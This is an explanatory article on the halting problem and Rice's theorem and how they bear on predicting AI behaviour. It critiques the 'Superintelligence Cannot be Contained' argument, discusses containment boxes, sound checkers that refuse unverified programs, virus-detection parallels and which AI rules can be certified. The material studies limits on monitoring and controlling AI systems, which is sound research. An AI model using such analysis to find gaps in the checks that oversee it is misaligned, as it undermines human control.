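# Rice's theorem, the halting problem and the prediction of AI behaviour

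## What do the halting problem and Rice's theorem prove?

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems an algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, can solve. Two of its central results concern algorithms that examine computer programs. The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. No algorithm does this correctly in every case. Rice's theorem extends this impossibility to almost every question about what a program computes. Henry Gordon Rice proved it in his 1951 dissertation at Syracuse University and published it in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). Several authors have since applied the two results to AI systems. Whether their conclusions follow depends on details that short summaries often omit, especially the order of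 the words "every" and "some".

### Programs as inputs to other programs

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer follows one step at a time on some input. The run either ends, usually with an output, or goes on forever. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, made this idea precise. His machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol on that square determine what it prints or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. Turing argued that such a machine can do any calculation a person can do on paper, though he admitted that any argument for this must ultimately appeal to intuition. He also outlined a proof that Alonzo Church's very different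 definition of calculability is equivalent to his own.

A program's instructions are text, so a simple code can turn them into a number. Turing did this for a machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately without end, and got 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. The encoding matters because it lets one program take another as its input, just as it can take a spreadsheet or a poem.

Turing then described a single machine that reads a description of any other machine from its tape and computes whatever that machine would compute. A machine or programming language is universal, or Turing-complete, if it can run any program given unlimited time and memory. Every general-purpose programming language is universal.

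A yes-or-no question about programs is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly, in finite time, for every program in the class under discussion. For example, "is this program's text more than a hundred characters long?" is decidable because an algorithm can count the characters. Here, a checker is a procedure that reads a program and reports whether it has a given property. A checker is always-correct if it gives the right answer on every program in the class and never abstains. A property is decidable exactly when an always-correct checker for it exists.

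### The halting problem and the diagonal program

Running a program can show that it halts but can't show that it runs forever, because a program still going after a year might stop the next day. A halting checker that is always correct therefore has to analyse the program's text. This is easy for many programs. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print a word will halt, and one that consists of an unconditional loop will not. The remaining question is whether one method could work for every program.

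It cannot, and the usual proof takes a few lines. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set it out roughly as follows. Suppose an always-correct checker HALTS exists, and use it as a component of another program:

```
HALTS(p, x):
    # assumed to exist, to be always correct and always to finish
    # returns YES if program p halts on input x, otherwise NO

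DIAGONAL(p):
    if HALTS(p, p) = YES:
        loop forever
    else:
        halt
```

DIAGONAL takes a program p, uses HALTS to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. (A program can take its own text as input, just as a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code.) When DIAGONAL runs on its own text, HALTS must return YES or NO, because it always finishes. If HALTS returns YES, DIAGONAL goes into the loop, so YES was wrong. If HALTS returns NO, DIAGONAL halts at once, so NO was wrong. The rest of DIAGONAL is an ordinary conditional and an ordinary loop, so the assumption that HALTS exists must be false.

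DIAGONAL is named after the diagonal of an infinite table. The table has a row for each program and a column for each program's text as input, and each cell contains YES if the row's program halts on the column's input and NO if it doesn't. On the diagonal, each program's input is its own text. DIAGONAL halts on a program's text if the diagonal entry for that program is NO, and runs forever if it is YES, so its pattern of halting differs from every row in at least one cell. But if HALTS existed, DIAGONAL would be a program and its pattern would have to match one of the rows, so HALTS cannot exist.

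This kind of proof can make readers suspicious. Turing thought a closely related argument might leave the reader feeling that "there must be something wrong", and he gave a longer proof instead. The argument also works without the impossible object. If HALTS is replaced with any real program C that somebody offers as a halting checker, the result is a real program too. When it runs on its own text, C either returns the wrong answer about it or never returns an answer. The proof therefore shows how to write a counterexample for each candidate checker. Boyer and Moore (1982), in *A Mechanical Proof of the Unsolvability of the Halting Problem*, supplied the definitions and intermediate lemmas and had a computer program check the reasoning, for programs in a version of the language LISP.

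A program that consults a checker or predictor about itself and then does the opposite is called a diagonal program. Diagonal programs can be used to prove results about much more than halting. Hamkins and Nenu use one to show that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever print the symbol 0. Their program halts without printing 0 if the checker predicts that it will print one, and otherwise prints 0 immediately.

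That printing question is the one Turing dealt with in his 1936 paper. The paper contains neither the halting theorem nor the proof above, though textbooks routinely credit it with both, and the word "halt" does not appear in it. Turing's machines compute the endless digits of real numbers, so the successful ones run forever. He first proved that no machine can tell whether a given machine will print infinitely many digits. This question is strictly harder than halting, because even a device that answered every halting question would not settle it. From there he derived the result about printing a given symbol. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) traces the modern statement to Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name to Martin Davis's 1958 textbook, and concludes that crediting Turing is a mistake. Hamkins and Nenu are more lenient and write that Turing "essentially proved"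 the theorem. They reason that having a program print a special symbol just before it halts turns any halting question into a printing question, and that the translation back is just as easy.

### Why halting can be confirmed and running forever cannot

In general, it is easier to confirm that a program halts than that it runs forever. A property is confirmable (textbooks say semi-decidable) if some procedure eventually returns yes for every program that has it and never returns yes for a program that lacks it. Halting is confirmable because we can run the program and return yes if it stops.

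No procedure can eventually confirm, for every program that runs forever, that it will never stop. Suppose one could. Then we could take any program and run it while applying the procedure to it, alternating one step of each. The program either halts or runs forever, so one of the two processes must finish, and whichever finishes tells us whether the program halts. That would give us an always-correct halting checker. No such checker exists, so the procedure can't exist either.

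An observer who keeps a record of a machine's run can detect some endless runs. If the machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same tape and the same scanned square, it will repeat the same cycle forever. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the difficulty comes entirely from runs that neither halt nor repeat. One of their examples, slightly adapted, is a program that starts from some enormous number and searches upwards for a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by two), halting when it finds one. Mathematicians do not know whether such pairs ever run out. If they do, and the program starts beyond the last pair, it will check larger and larger numbers forever without returning to an earlier state. An observer who has watched it check a billion numbers without success still cannot rule out that it will halt on the next one.

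### Rice's theorem, worked on one property

Extending the halting result to other properties takes a reduction, which translates one problem into another so that solving the second would solve the first. The direction is easy to get backwards. To prove that a new problem is unsolvable, one translates a problem already known to be unsolvable, such as the halting problem, into the new one. A solution to the new problem would then solve the old one, which is impossible.

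Take the property "returns COOPERATE on input 7", and suppose an always-correct checker for it exists. Somebody turns up with a machine T and an input w and wants to know whether T halts on w. The checker would let them find out:

```
COOPERATES_ON_7(p):
    # assumed to exist, to be always correct and always to finish
    # returns YES if program p returns COOPERATE on input 7, otherwise NO

HALTS(T, w):
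    write the text of this new program B:
        B(x):
            run T on w          # ignore x, discard any output of T
            return COOPERATE
    return COOPERATES_ON_7(B)
```

If T halts on w, then B gets past its first line and returns COOPERATE on every input, including 7, so the checker returns YES. If T runs forever on w, then B never reaches its second line and returns nothing on any input, so the checker returns NO. Either way, the checker's verdict on B is the correct answer about T. HALTS never runs B. It only writes B's text, by copying T and w into a template, and passes that text to a checker that by assumption always finishes, so HALTS always finishes too. HALTS would therefore be an always-correct halting checker. No such checker exists, so COOPERATES_ON_7 does not exist either.

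Little in this argument depended on 7 or on COOPERATE. A semantic property is a property of what a program computes (which inputs lead to which outputs, and on which inputs it returns nothing), not of how its text is written. A non-trivial property is one that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem is that no non-trivial semantic property of programs in a universal language is decidable. Röger (2021) gives the informal version in the lecture slides *Rice's Theorem*: "every non-trivial question about what a given Turing machine computes is undecidable".

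The general proof uses the same construction. Let P be any non-trivial semantic property, and let LOOP be a program that never returns anything on any input. Suppose first that LOOP lacks P. Because P is non-trivial, some program K has it. Given T and w, let B be the program that first runs T on w and then runs K on its own input x, returning whatever K returns. If T halts on w, B computes what K computes, so B has P. If T runs forever, B computes what LOOP computes, so B lacks P. Running a checker for P on B would again settle whether T halts on w. If LOOP has P instead, the same argument applies to the opposite property, "lacks P", because swapping the answers YES and NO turns a checker for one property into a checker for the other.

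The proof needs P to be both non-trivial and semantic. If P were trivial, there might be no K to put into B. B's text also differs from K's, so the two programs are guaranteed the same verdict only because P is semantic.

Rice stated the result for sets of numbers and the programs that list them. He explained in plain language that no general method exists for getting any information about a set from the program that lists it. He immediately added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

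### What the program returns, and what its text contains

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains the word COOPERATE, which a text search can decide. But whether the word appears is a poor guide to what the program returns. The program B above contains COOPERATE whatever T does, yet in half the cases it never returns it. Another program can return COOPERATE without containing the word, by joining COOP to ERATE.

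Less obviously, Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on how a program computes its result, such as "halts on input 7 within 1,000 steps". This property describes behaviour in the everyday sense, but two programs can return identical outputs on every input while one takes ten steps and the other ten million. A checker can decide whether a program has the property by running it on input 7 for 1,000 steps.

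Trivial properties are decidable because the answer is the same for every program. For example, every program either returns COOPERATE on input 7 or does not, so a checker for this property can return YES without reading the program.

A procedure can confirm some undecidable properties when they hold, but not others. For example, it can confirm that a program returns COOPERATE on input 7 by running the program on 7 and waiting. Rice described a general method for confirming such properties. The procedure generates a list, possibly infinite, of finite pieces of output, any one of which is enough to establish the property, and approves a program once it has produced one of them. Rice conjectured that every confirmable semantic property can be confirmed this way. Later mathematicians proved his conjecture, which textbooks now call the Rice–Shapiro theorem.

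A prohibition such as "never returns DEFECT on any input" is not confirmable. LOOP has this property, since it never returns anything, and Rice proved that no non-trivial semantic property that LOOP has is confirmable. To see why, let B be a program that runs T on w and then returns DEFECT. B obeys the prohibition exactly when T runs forever on w, so a procedure that could confirm obedience could also confirm that a program runs forever, which no procedure can do in general. A violation is confirmable, because a single returned DEFECT is enough.

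| Property of a program | Kind | Decidable? | Confirmable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its text contains the word COOPERATE | textual | yes | yes |
| It halts on input 7 within 1,000 steps | about the run, not the result | yes | yes |
| It returns COOPERATE on input 7, or it does not | semantic, trivial | yes | yes |
| It returns COOPERATE on input 7 | semantic, non-trivial | no | yes |
| It never returns DEFECT on any input | semantic, non-trivial | no | no |

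One might suspect that all of this comes from admitting programs that run forever, and that a guarantee of halting would make the difficulty disappear. For a question about a single input it does. If a program is sure to halt on 7, run it on 7 and look. For questions about infinitely many inputs it does not. Given T and w, consider this program:

```
B(n):
    run T on w for n steps
    if T has halted by then: return DEFECT
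    else:                    return COOPERATE
```

B clearly halts on every input. But B returns DEFECT on some input if and only if T halts on w, so no algorithm can decide which programs will ever return DEFECT, even among programs that always halt. Rice proved the corresponding general result for the sets of values that always-halting programs list. He noted that it still holds when the programs are further restricted to those computing primitive recursive functions, which are roughly the functions a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they begin.

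### The order of "every" and "some"

The halting theorem proves that every checker fails on some program and input. That program and input can differ from one checker to the next, so the theorem does not prove that there is a single program on which every checker fails. Similarly, the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that someone is everyone's mother.

Undecidability is a property of an infinite class of questions that a single method must answer, never of a single program run on a single input. Suppose one checker always returns YES and another always returns NO. Any given program either halts on a given input or does not, so one of the two checkers is right about that case. This is no practical help, since nobody may know which one it is.

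The diagonal program depends on the checker that gets it wrong, because its text contains that checker. If D is the diagonal program built from a checker C, a different checker can still be right about D. The simplest is C with an extra line at the top that recognises D and returns the correct answer. The patched checker then has a different diagonal program, which can be handled with another patch, and so on without end.

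Rice's theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes abstains, because the theorem only concerns checkers that answer correctly for every program. Suppose a checker runs a program on input 7 for a million steps, approves it if it has returned COOPERATE by then, and otherwise abstains. Computer scientists call this checker sound because it never approves a program that lacks the property.

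People can sometimes use a short argument to predict correctly what a program will do, even when a checker cannot. Suppose they know that C never gives a wrong answer about halting, though it may sometimes run forever without answering. If C answered YES about D running on its own text, D would loop, and if C answered NO, D would halt. Either answer would be wrong, so C never answers. D waits forever for C's answer and therefore does not halt on its own text.

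## How does the containment argument apply them to superintelligent AI?

A widely reported argument uses the halting problem to conclude that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds. It appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* as *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), and a preprint (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) contains the same proof. The proof is short and its central theorem is correct, but that doesn't settle how relevant it is to superintelligence.

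### From halting to harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted proposals for controlling a superintelligence into two classes. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by keeping it in a sealed environment. Motivation selection means trying to give it goals that serve human interests. Alfonseca and colleagues review both, then assume the best case, a perfect box in which the AI could harm nobody while experts tested it. They ask whether the experts could be certain of deciding correctly whether to let it out.

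The AI in this argument is a program R. It takes the state of the world, D, as its input, and it acts on the world according to its output. Two functions make up the containment problem:

```
Harm(R, D):
    # assumed to exist, to be always correct and always to finish
    # returns TRUE if running R on D harms humans, otherwise FALSE

Control(R, D):
    if Harm(R, D) = TRUE: do not run R on D
    else:                 run R on D
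```

Control has to stop every harmful run and allow every harmless one. Without the second requirement, containment would be easy, because a Control that never ran anything would harm nobody. Alfonseca and colleagues object that complete isolation would give up the benefits of having the AI. The title of their paper therefore means that no algorithm can sort all the harmful runs from all the harmless ones in advance, not that a superintelligence would escape any confinement.

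To prove this, they write a third program:

```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run T on I          # T is isolated from the outside world
    HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans() stands for an explicit routine that harms people and finishes in finite time. HaltHarm reaches it only if T halts on I, and T cannot hurt anybody while it runs in isolation. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T halts on I. Harm could then always correctly decide whether T halts on I, which no program can do for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist. This result is Theorem 1 of the paper. The reduction is the same as the one for "returns COOPERATE on input 7", with harm in place of COOPERATE.

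T must be isolated, because if it could do harm and then run forever, Harm would return TRUE for a program that never halts, and the translation would fail. Evans's 2017 essay *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* uses the same construction for computer viruses. It handles this problem by redirecting all the simulated program's writes to a shadow copy of the file system and destroying the copy afterwards.

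Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that Harm would have to simulate R running on D, because checking must not itself harm anyone. This does not follow, since a checker can instead analyse a program's text, for instance by finding that it contains no instruction that could affect the outside world. Theorem 1 holds without the claim, because it rules out an always-correct Harm whatever method Harm uses.

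### From all programs to a superintelligence

Theorem 1 concerns programs in general, and Assumption 2 connects it to superintelligence. The assumption has three parts: a superintelligent program R can simulate a universal machine, its possible inputs D include every input that a universal machine can run on, and its language contains the operation HarmHumans(). To support this assumption, Alfonseca and colleagues cite the arbitrary complexity of such a program and of the world, along with Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine.

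They then state Corollary 3, that the containment problem is incomputable, by which they mean that no single algorithm solves every instance of the problem. Read that way, the corollary is true, but it follows from Theorem 1 alone and has no special connection with superintelligence. The rest of the argument, from "no checker works for all programs" to "no checker works for a superintelligence", depends on Assumption 2.

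Alfonseca and colleagues also apply Rice's theorem to recognising superintelligence. They infer that "displays superintelligence" is undecidable, because it is a property that some programs have and others lack, and that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived".

The containment argument uses a version of Rice's theorem that covers any non-trivial property and leaves out the condition that the property be semantic. The omission matters because intelligence presumably depends partly on speed. If a program that gave brilliant answers after a billion years would not count as superintelligent, then superintelligence depends on running time, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

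Passing an exam with a fixed list of questions and a time limit is a decidable property, and without the time limit it is still confirmable. Designing an exam that measures intelligence well may be very hard, but not because of Rice's theorem.

### Concessions in the paper and claims in the press release

After Corollary 3, the journal version adds a qualification that the 2016 preprint lacks. Programmers make progress on other incomputable problems, such as verifying source code, by accepting approximate solutions. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case we would have to live with "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This claim is much weaker than the one in the title, since an engineer who could get the chance of error below one in a trillion would not normally call the problem unsolvable.

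The qualification also leaves open which errors the checker makes. Approving a harmful program could be a catastrophe, while refusing a harmless one wastes a useful program. A sound checker never approves a harmful program but may refuse harmless ones, and Theorem 1 doesn't rule out sound checkers. Since a checker that refuses everything is sound, a sound checker's practical value depends on how many useful programs it can approve.

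In their closing discussion, Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that people run billions of programs on connected machines with no formal guarantee that any of them is safe. Nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't lead to a nuclear launch, yet people use their phones every day, confident for all practical purposes that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical safety would carry over to a superintelligence, partly because systems that learn are harder to make assumptions about, but they write that computability theory "cannot answer this question". They claim only that the theory limits the use of one AI to guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another.

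Cebrian and his co-author Iyad Rahwan worked at a Max Planck institute, and the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, omitted both concessions. It described control of a superintelligent AI as "fundamentally impossible". It correctly stated that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world, but its headline replaced "contain" with "control", which covers far more. Theorem 1 is about checking finished programs. It doesn't show that motivation selection must fail, since people might succeed in building a system with good goals even if no checker could certify every such system.

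Rahwan said in the release that a containment algorithm might stop working without anyone noticing, because its users could not tell whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped in order to contain the AI. This fairly describes a checker that simulates the AI and waits for something to happen, but not a checker with a deadline. If the checker refuses every program it has not cleared within an hour, its users always have an answer after an hour, but it will also refuse some harmless programs.

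### The precedent of computer viruses

Computer security researchers have known of a very similar theorem since the 1980s. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, showed that no program can tell viruses from other programs without error. On his definition, a virus is a program that can infect others, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of it. The copy need not be identical to the original.

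Cohen's proof supposes that D is a perfect virus detector and constructs a diagonal program, which runs D on its own code and infects another program only if D classifies that code as harmless. Either classification is therefore wrong. As *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* points out, the same proof works if copying is replaced with any other behaviour. Harming humans is one such behaviour, so Alfonseca and colleagues could have proved their Theorem 1 by Cohen's method instead.

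Viruses were also a practical threat. Cohen (1987) reports in *Computer Viruses* that he wrote his first one in eight hours in November 1983 and, with permission, released it five times on a shared Unix system. Each time the attacker gained full rights over the system within an hour, and once in under five minutes. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only provably safe policy, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Alfonseca and colleagues face the same choice between isolation and usefulness with their sealed box.

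Cohen still saw a use for detection. He observed that some scheme can detect any particular virus, but that for each scheme an attacker can write a virus that evades it. His example virus began with the line 1234567, so a scanner could catch it by looking for that line, but an attacker who knew this could change the line to 123456. He suggested accepting some false alarms and some missed viruses in return for catching many real ones.

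A later result seems to contradict the first half of his observation. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White showed that undetectable viruses exist, a result that 3OHA's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) pairs with Cohen's theorem. Their virus rewrites itself as it spreads, so "the virus" is an endless family of programs. For any proposed detector, one member of the family contains that detector and does the opposite of what it predicts. It is still possible to detect a given member, but no detector can identify the whole family without error.

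Antivirus companies built scanners anyway, along the lines Cohen had suggested. The scanners search files for code sequences known from earlier viruses and for instructions typical of malicious programs. Some run a suspicious file inside a simulated computer and check whether it tries to copy itself or hide. These methods miss some viruses and flag some harmless files. Evans describes the vendors' problem as a trade-off between annoying customers with false alarms and letting too many real viruses through.

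This history shows that we can infer little about how useful imperfect detection will be from a theorem that perfect detection is impossible. It is less reassuring about superintelligence. A scanner can miss a new virus without disaster because the damage is usually limited and the vendor can issue an update the next day. If a single missed case could cause irreversible harm, the same error rate would be unacceptable. But this worry is about the harm errors could do, and it would apply just as much if the halting problem were decidable and the available checkers were merely unreliable.

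### Being able to run any program, and actually running it

Many popular summaries presented the paper as a proof that nobody can design complex AI without unintended consequences. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge then published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* in February 2021. The response accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it.

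Rice's theorem rules out a procedure for predicting the behaviour of every program, but engineers want to know about particular programs. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable, although it is written in the same universal language as the unpredictable ones. CSER compares this with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

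CSER recognises that Assumption 2 is meant to block this objection. If a superintelligence might execute any program as a subroutine, then predicting its behaviour would require predicting every program. CSER replies that its designers could build it not to execute arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, and a capable system would mostly run programs that are likely to finish and be useful. CSER also uses Turing's remark about the person with pencil and paper against the containment argument. People can work through any program by hand, but they have reasons for choosing the ones they do, and hardly anyone would call people unpredictable in principle.

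Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which argues that powerful AI systems are uncontainable, describes the proof as successful "only for arbitrary programs".

The distinction between particular and arbitrary programs needs some care, though, because HaltHarm is itself a particular program. Its text never changes, and only its input (T, I) does. Theorem 1 therefore shows that no checker can predict this one program correctly on every input. If a superintelligence were like HaltHarm in the relevant way, having its exact code would not be enough to predict it on every input. So the question is whether Assumption 2 makes a superintelligence like HaltHarm. It does not, as a small program shows:

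```
SAFE_RUN(T, I):
    run T on I, skipping every call to HarmHumans()
    print the result
```

SAFE_RUN meets every condition in Assumption 2. It can simulate any machine on any input, it accepts every such input, and its language contains HarmHumans(). Yet it never harms anyone in the paper's sense, so a checker that returns FALSE for SAFE_RUN on every input is always correct about it. Theorem 1 requires a program that runs an arbitrary T and then does harm if T halts. Nothing in the idea of superintelligence implies that a program able to run T will also do harm when T halts.

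Printed text can also do harm if somebody reads it and acts on it. If printing a certain dangerous text counts as harm, the impossibility returns, because no algorithm can decide, for every T and I, whether SAFE_RUN will print that text. This result applies to any system that will run whatever program it receives, for as long as the program takes, and pass the result on unfiltered. Designers can avoid it by restricting any of those three things, but the system would be less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues think designers could not accept that loss if the system is to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change.

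A repaired version of the argument shows that, if at least one harmless superintelligent program exists, no checker can correctly classify every superintelligent program as harmful or harmless. Suppose S is such a harmless program. For any program T and input I, a programmer could write a variant of S that does everything S does while running T on I in the background, and that harms humans if and only if T halts. The variant would be about as capable as S. An always-correct checker for superintelligent programs would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Because this result concerns an infinite class of programs, S's developers could still know, and even prove, that S itself is harmless.

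SAFE_RUN also shows an oddity in the paper's model. Because HarmHumans() is a labelled operation, an interpreter can refuse to carry it out and run the rest of the program, without predicting anything. Evans makes the same point about viruses. The impossibility theorem does not cover systems that modify a suspicious program or watch it and intervene, and he sees no theoretical reason why these could not be perfect.

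He thinks the difficulty is defining malicious behaviour precisely enough to stop it without also stopping useful work. Cohen had already run into this problem, because his definition of a virus includes a compiler that compiles a new version of itself. Harm to humans is much harder to define, since the same email might be a courtesy or the start of a fraud, depending on who reads it. This is a serious obstacle to containing an AI, but Theorem 1 avoids it by using a label for harm in place of a definition.

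### Which rules can a checker confirm?

Theorem 1 shows that harm is undecidable, but it does not distinguish between confirming harm and confirming harmlessness. If running R on D calls HarmHumans(), a checker that simulates the run in isolation will eventually see the call, so harm can be confirmed. No general procedure can confirm harmlessness, for the same reason that none can confirm "never returns DEFECT". Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, builds on the reduction from halting to harm and asks how far this asymmetry extends to other rules for AI.

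Pérez-Acle considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that decides from the code whether each one may run. The gatekeeper has no time limit, but it must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. He considers three rules. A program must never perform a certain forbidden operation, its published output must be the same whichever of two secrets it holds, and it must eventually answer every request.

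| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every breach? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | yes | no |
| Never let the published output depend on the secret | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |

To show that neither side is confirmable for secrecy, Pérez-Acle needs two programs. In slightly condensed form, with T and w as before, they are:

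```
KEEPS_IF_FOREVER(secret):
    run T on w
    publish secret

LEAKS_IF_FOREVER(secret):
    if secret = 1: run T on w
    publish 0
```

KEEPS_IF_FOREVER publishes the secret if T halts on w, so the secret is safe only if T runs forever. A procedure that could confirm every case of secrecy could therefore confirm that T runs forever, which no procedure can do in general.

LEAKS_IF_FOREVER, by contrast, leaks the secret only if T runs forever. If T halts, the program publishes 0 whatever the secret is. If T runs forever, the program publishes 0 when the secret is 0 and nothing when the secret is 1. Nobody can confirm this leak in general, because an observer who sees no output can't tell whether the program will stay silent or is just slow. Many other leaks are easy to confirm. If a program publishes "0" for one secret and "1" for the other, running it once with each secret is enough.

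The rule about answering requests fails on both sides for similar reasons:

```
ANSWERS_IF_FOREVER(n):
    run T on w for n steps
    if T has halted by then: loop forever
    else:                    return 0

FAILS_IF_FOREVER(n):
    run T on w
    return 0
```

ANSWERS_IF_FOREVER answers every request n only if T never halts. If T halts after a thousand steps, the program answers every request below 1,000 and none from 1,000 on, so a long record of prompt answers doesn't guarantee that it will answer the next request. FAILS_IF_FOREVER breaks the rule exactly when T never halts, but a request that will never be answered looks the same as one that will be answered later.

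These two rules are harder to check than the prohibition. A device that answered every halting question would settle whether a program ever performs the forbidden operation, but Pérez-Acle shows that it would not always settle whether a program obeys the other two rules. He compares the rules to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The clause about inaction imposes a positive duty, like the duty to answer, and such duties are harder to certify than prohibitions.

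Pérez-Acle also shows that, for the simplest of the three rules, every sound checker fails to approve at least one harmless program of about its own size. Given any sound checker, he writes a slightly longer program that searches for the checker's approval of that same program and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The checker can never approve this program, because its approval would make the program harmful. The search therefore never succeeds, and the program is harmless.

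None of this implies that deployed systems fail, as Pérez-Acle himself says. In his model, the forbidden operation is a specified event, such as HarmHumans(), and programs may run without limit. He proves a counterpart of the Rice–Shapiro theorem for visible behaviour in this model. Under this theorem, a procedure can confirm that a program complies with a rule only if a finite record of what the program has done is enough to establish compliance, whatever the program does afterwards. Rules of the form "never" or "always eventually" fail this test, but a rule requiring the program to publish a signed statement before taking any other action on a particular input passes, because nothing the program does later can undo the publication. He therefore advises people who write rules for AI systems to require visible actions where they can.

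## Can a particular program be unpredictable, and how common are such programs?

The fact that no algorithm can predict every program does not mean that nobody can predict a particular program. *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source code*, a question on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless infers from the theorem that one AI could not read another's source code and reliably work out how it makes decisions, and could not even do this for its own code. A reply objects, as CSER did to the containment argument, that particular programs can still be predictable, and gives "return 0" as an example. The reply is right, but "return 0" is an easy case. Other programs may still be unpredictable, and such programs may be common.

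### One program always has a correct checker

In the formal sense, no yes-or-no question about a single program is undecidable. Take any program and ask whether it ever performs some forbidden operation. Here are two algorithms that answer:

```
ALWAYS_YES:  return YES
ALWAYS_NO:   return NO
```

The program either performs the operation at some point or never does, so one of these algorithms gives the correct answer in finite time. That is enough for the question to be decidable, even if nobody knows which algorithm is correct.

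The same reasoning covers any finite collection of programs. A million programs have 2^1,000,000 possible lists of yes-or-no answers, and one of those lists is correct. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, uses this fact to improve any halting checker. For any size limit, some version of the checker looks up the answer for every program up to that size in a table, and makes no mistakes on those programs.

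A particular program can therefore be unpredictable only in a different sense. People may lack a proof of which answer is correct, either because nobody has found one or because their axioms don't imply either answer. Both situations occur, and some of the programs involved are very short.

### A program that searches for a counterexample

Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Nobody has proved or refuted it. Pérez-Acle turns it into a program whose safety is an open problem:

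```
GOLDBACH:
    for n = 4, 6, 8, ... without end:
        if n is not the sum of two primes:
            perform the forbidden operation
```

GOLDBACH is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Any programmer will understand every line of it, but nobody can currently prove that it will never perform the forbidden operation.

Testing does not settle the matter. Pérez-Acle ran the program under tests of between 10 and 1,000,000 steps, and it passed them all. The longest test covered every even number up to 2,000,004. He also wrote a control program that searches for a counterexample to the false claim that every square is below one million, and it failed the test at step 1,001.

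However, we can know a lot about what a program will do in the next few decades without knowing what it will do eventually. Mathematicians have checked the even numbers up to 4 × 10^18 and found no exception. A computer that ran GOLDBACH at a billion even numbers per second would need about 63 years to get that far. We can therefore be certain that it would do nothing forbidden in that time, although nobody can certify what it would do afterwards.

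The same approach works for many other mathematical claims. If a claim is that every whole number has some property, and a computer can check the property for one number at a time, a program can search for an exception and halt if it finds one. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a Turing machine with only 25 internal states that halts if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. Another, with 744 states, does the same for the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the distribution of primes.

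### Busy beavers and the five-state machines

How small can a program be before people can predict everything of its size? A game that the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 gives a way to measure this. Take all the Turing machines that have n states and use two symbols, 0 and 1, and start each one on a tape filled with 0s. Some halt and the rest run forever. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. The machine that holds the record is the n-state busy beaver. (Radó also ranked machines by how many 1s they leave on the tape.)

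Anyone who knew S(n) could, in principle, determine whether any n-state machine halts when started on a blank tape by running it for S(n) steps. If it was still running after that, it would never halt. So no algorithm can compute S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm could be used to solve the halting problem. But each S(n) is a definite number, and mathematicians can try to find the values one at a time.

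The first four busy beaver numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady published a solution twenty years later. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this was the record, somebody would have to prove that every five-state machine still running at that point would run forever. Brady predicted in 1990 that nobody ever would. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, known as Skelet, published a program that, by his account, settled all but 43 of the five-state machines.

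Alfonseca and colleagues cite Skelet's list in their paper on containing superintelligence. They treat its roughly 40 machines, which people believed but could not prove would never halt, as a sign of how hard containment would be in practice. They argue that the AI programs in daily use are far more complex than a five-state machine, so determining whether a superintelligent machine can harm humans should be harder than determining whether a small machine is a busy beaver.

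In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up bbchallenge.org, an online collaboration whose contributors were mostly software engineers and students without academic posts. In 2024 they settled the five-state case by completing a proof that S(5) = 47,176,870. The 1989 machine is therefore the busy beaver, and none of the machines on Skelet's list runs for more steps before halting.

There are 16,679,880,978,201 ways to fill in the instruction table of a five-state machine, but many of these tables differ only in the names of the states or in instructions that the machine never reaches. The proof avoids these duplicates by filling in each table as the machine runs. It starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it needs a missing instruction. It then creates a new machine for each useful way of filling the gap and repeats the process with each one. This reduced the number of machines to 181,385,789.

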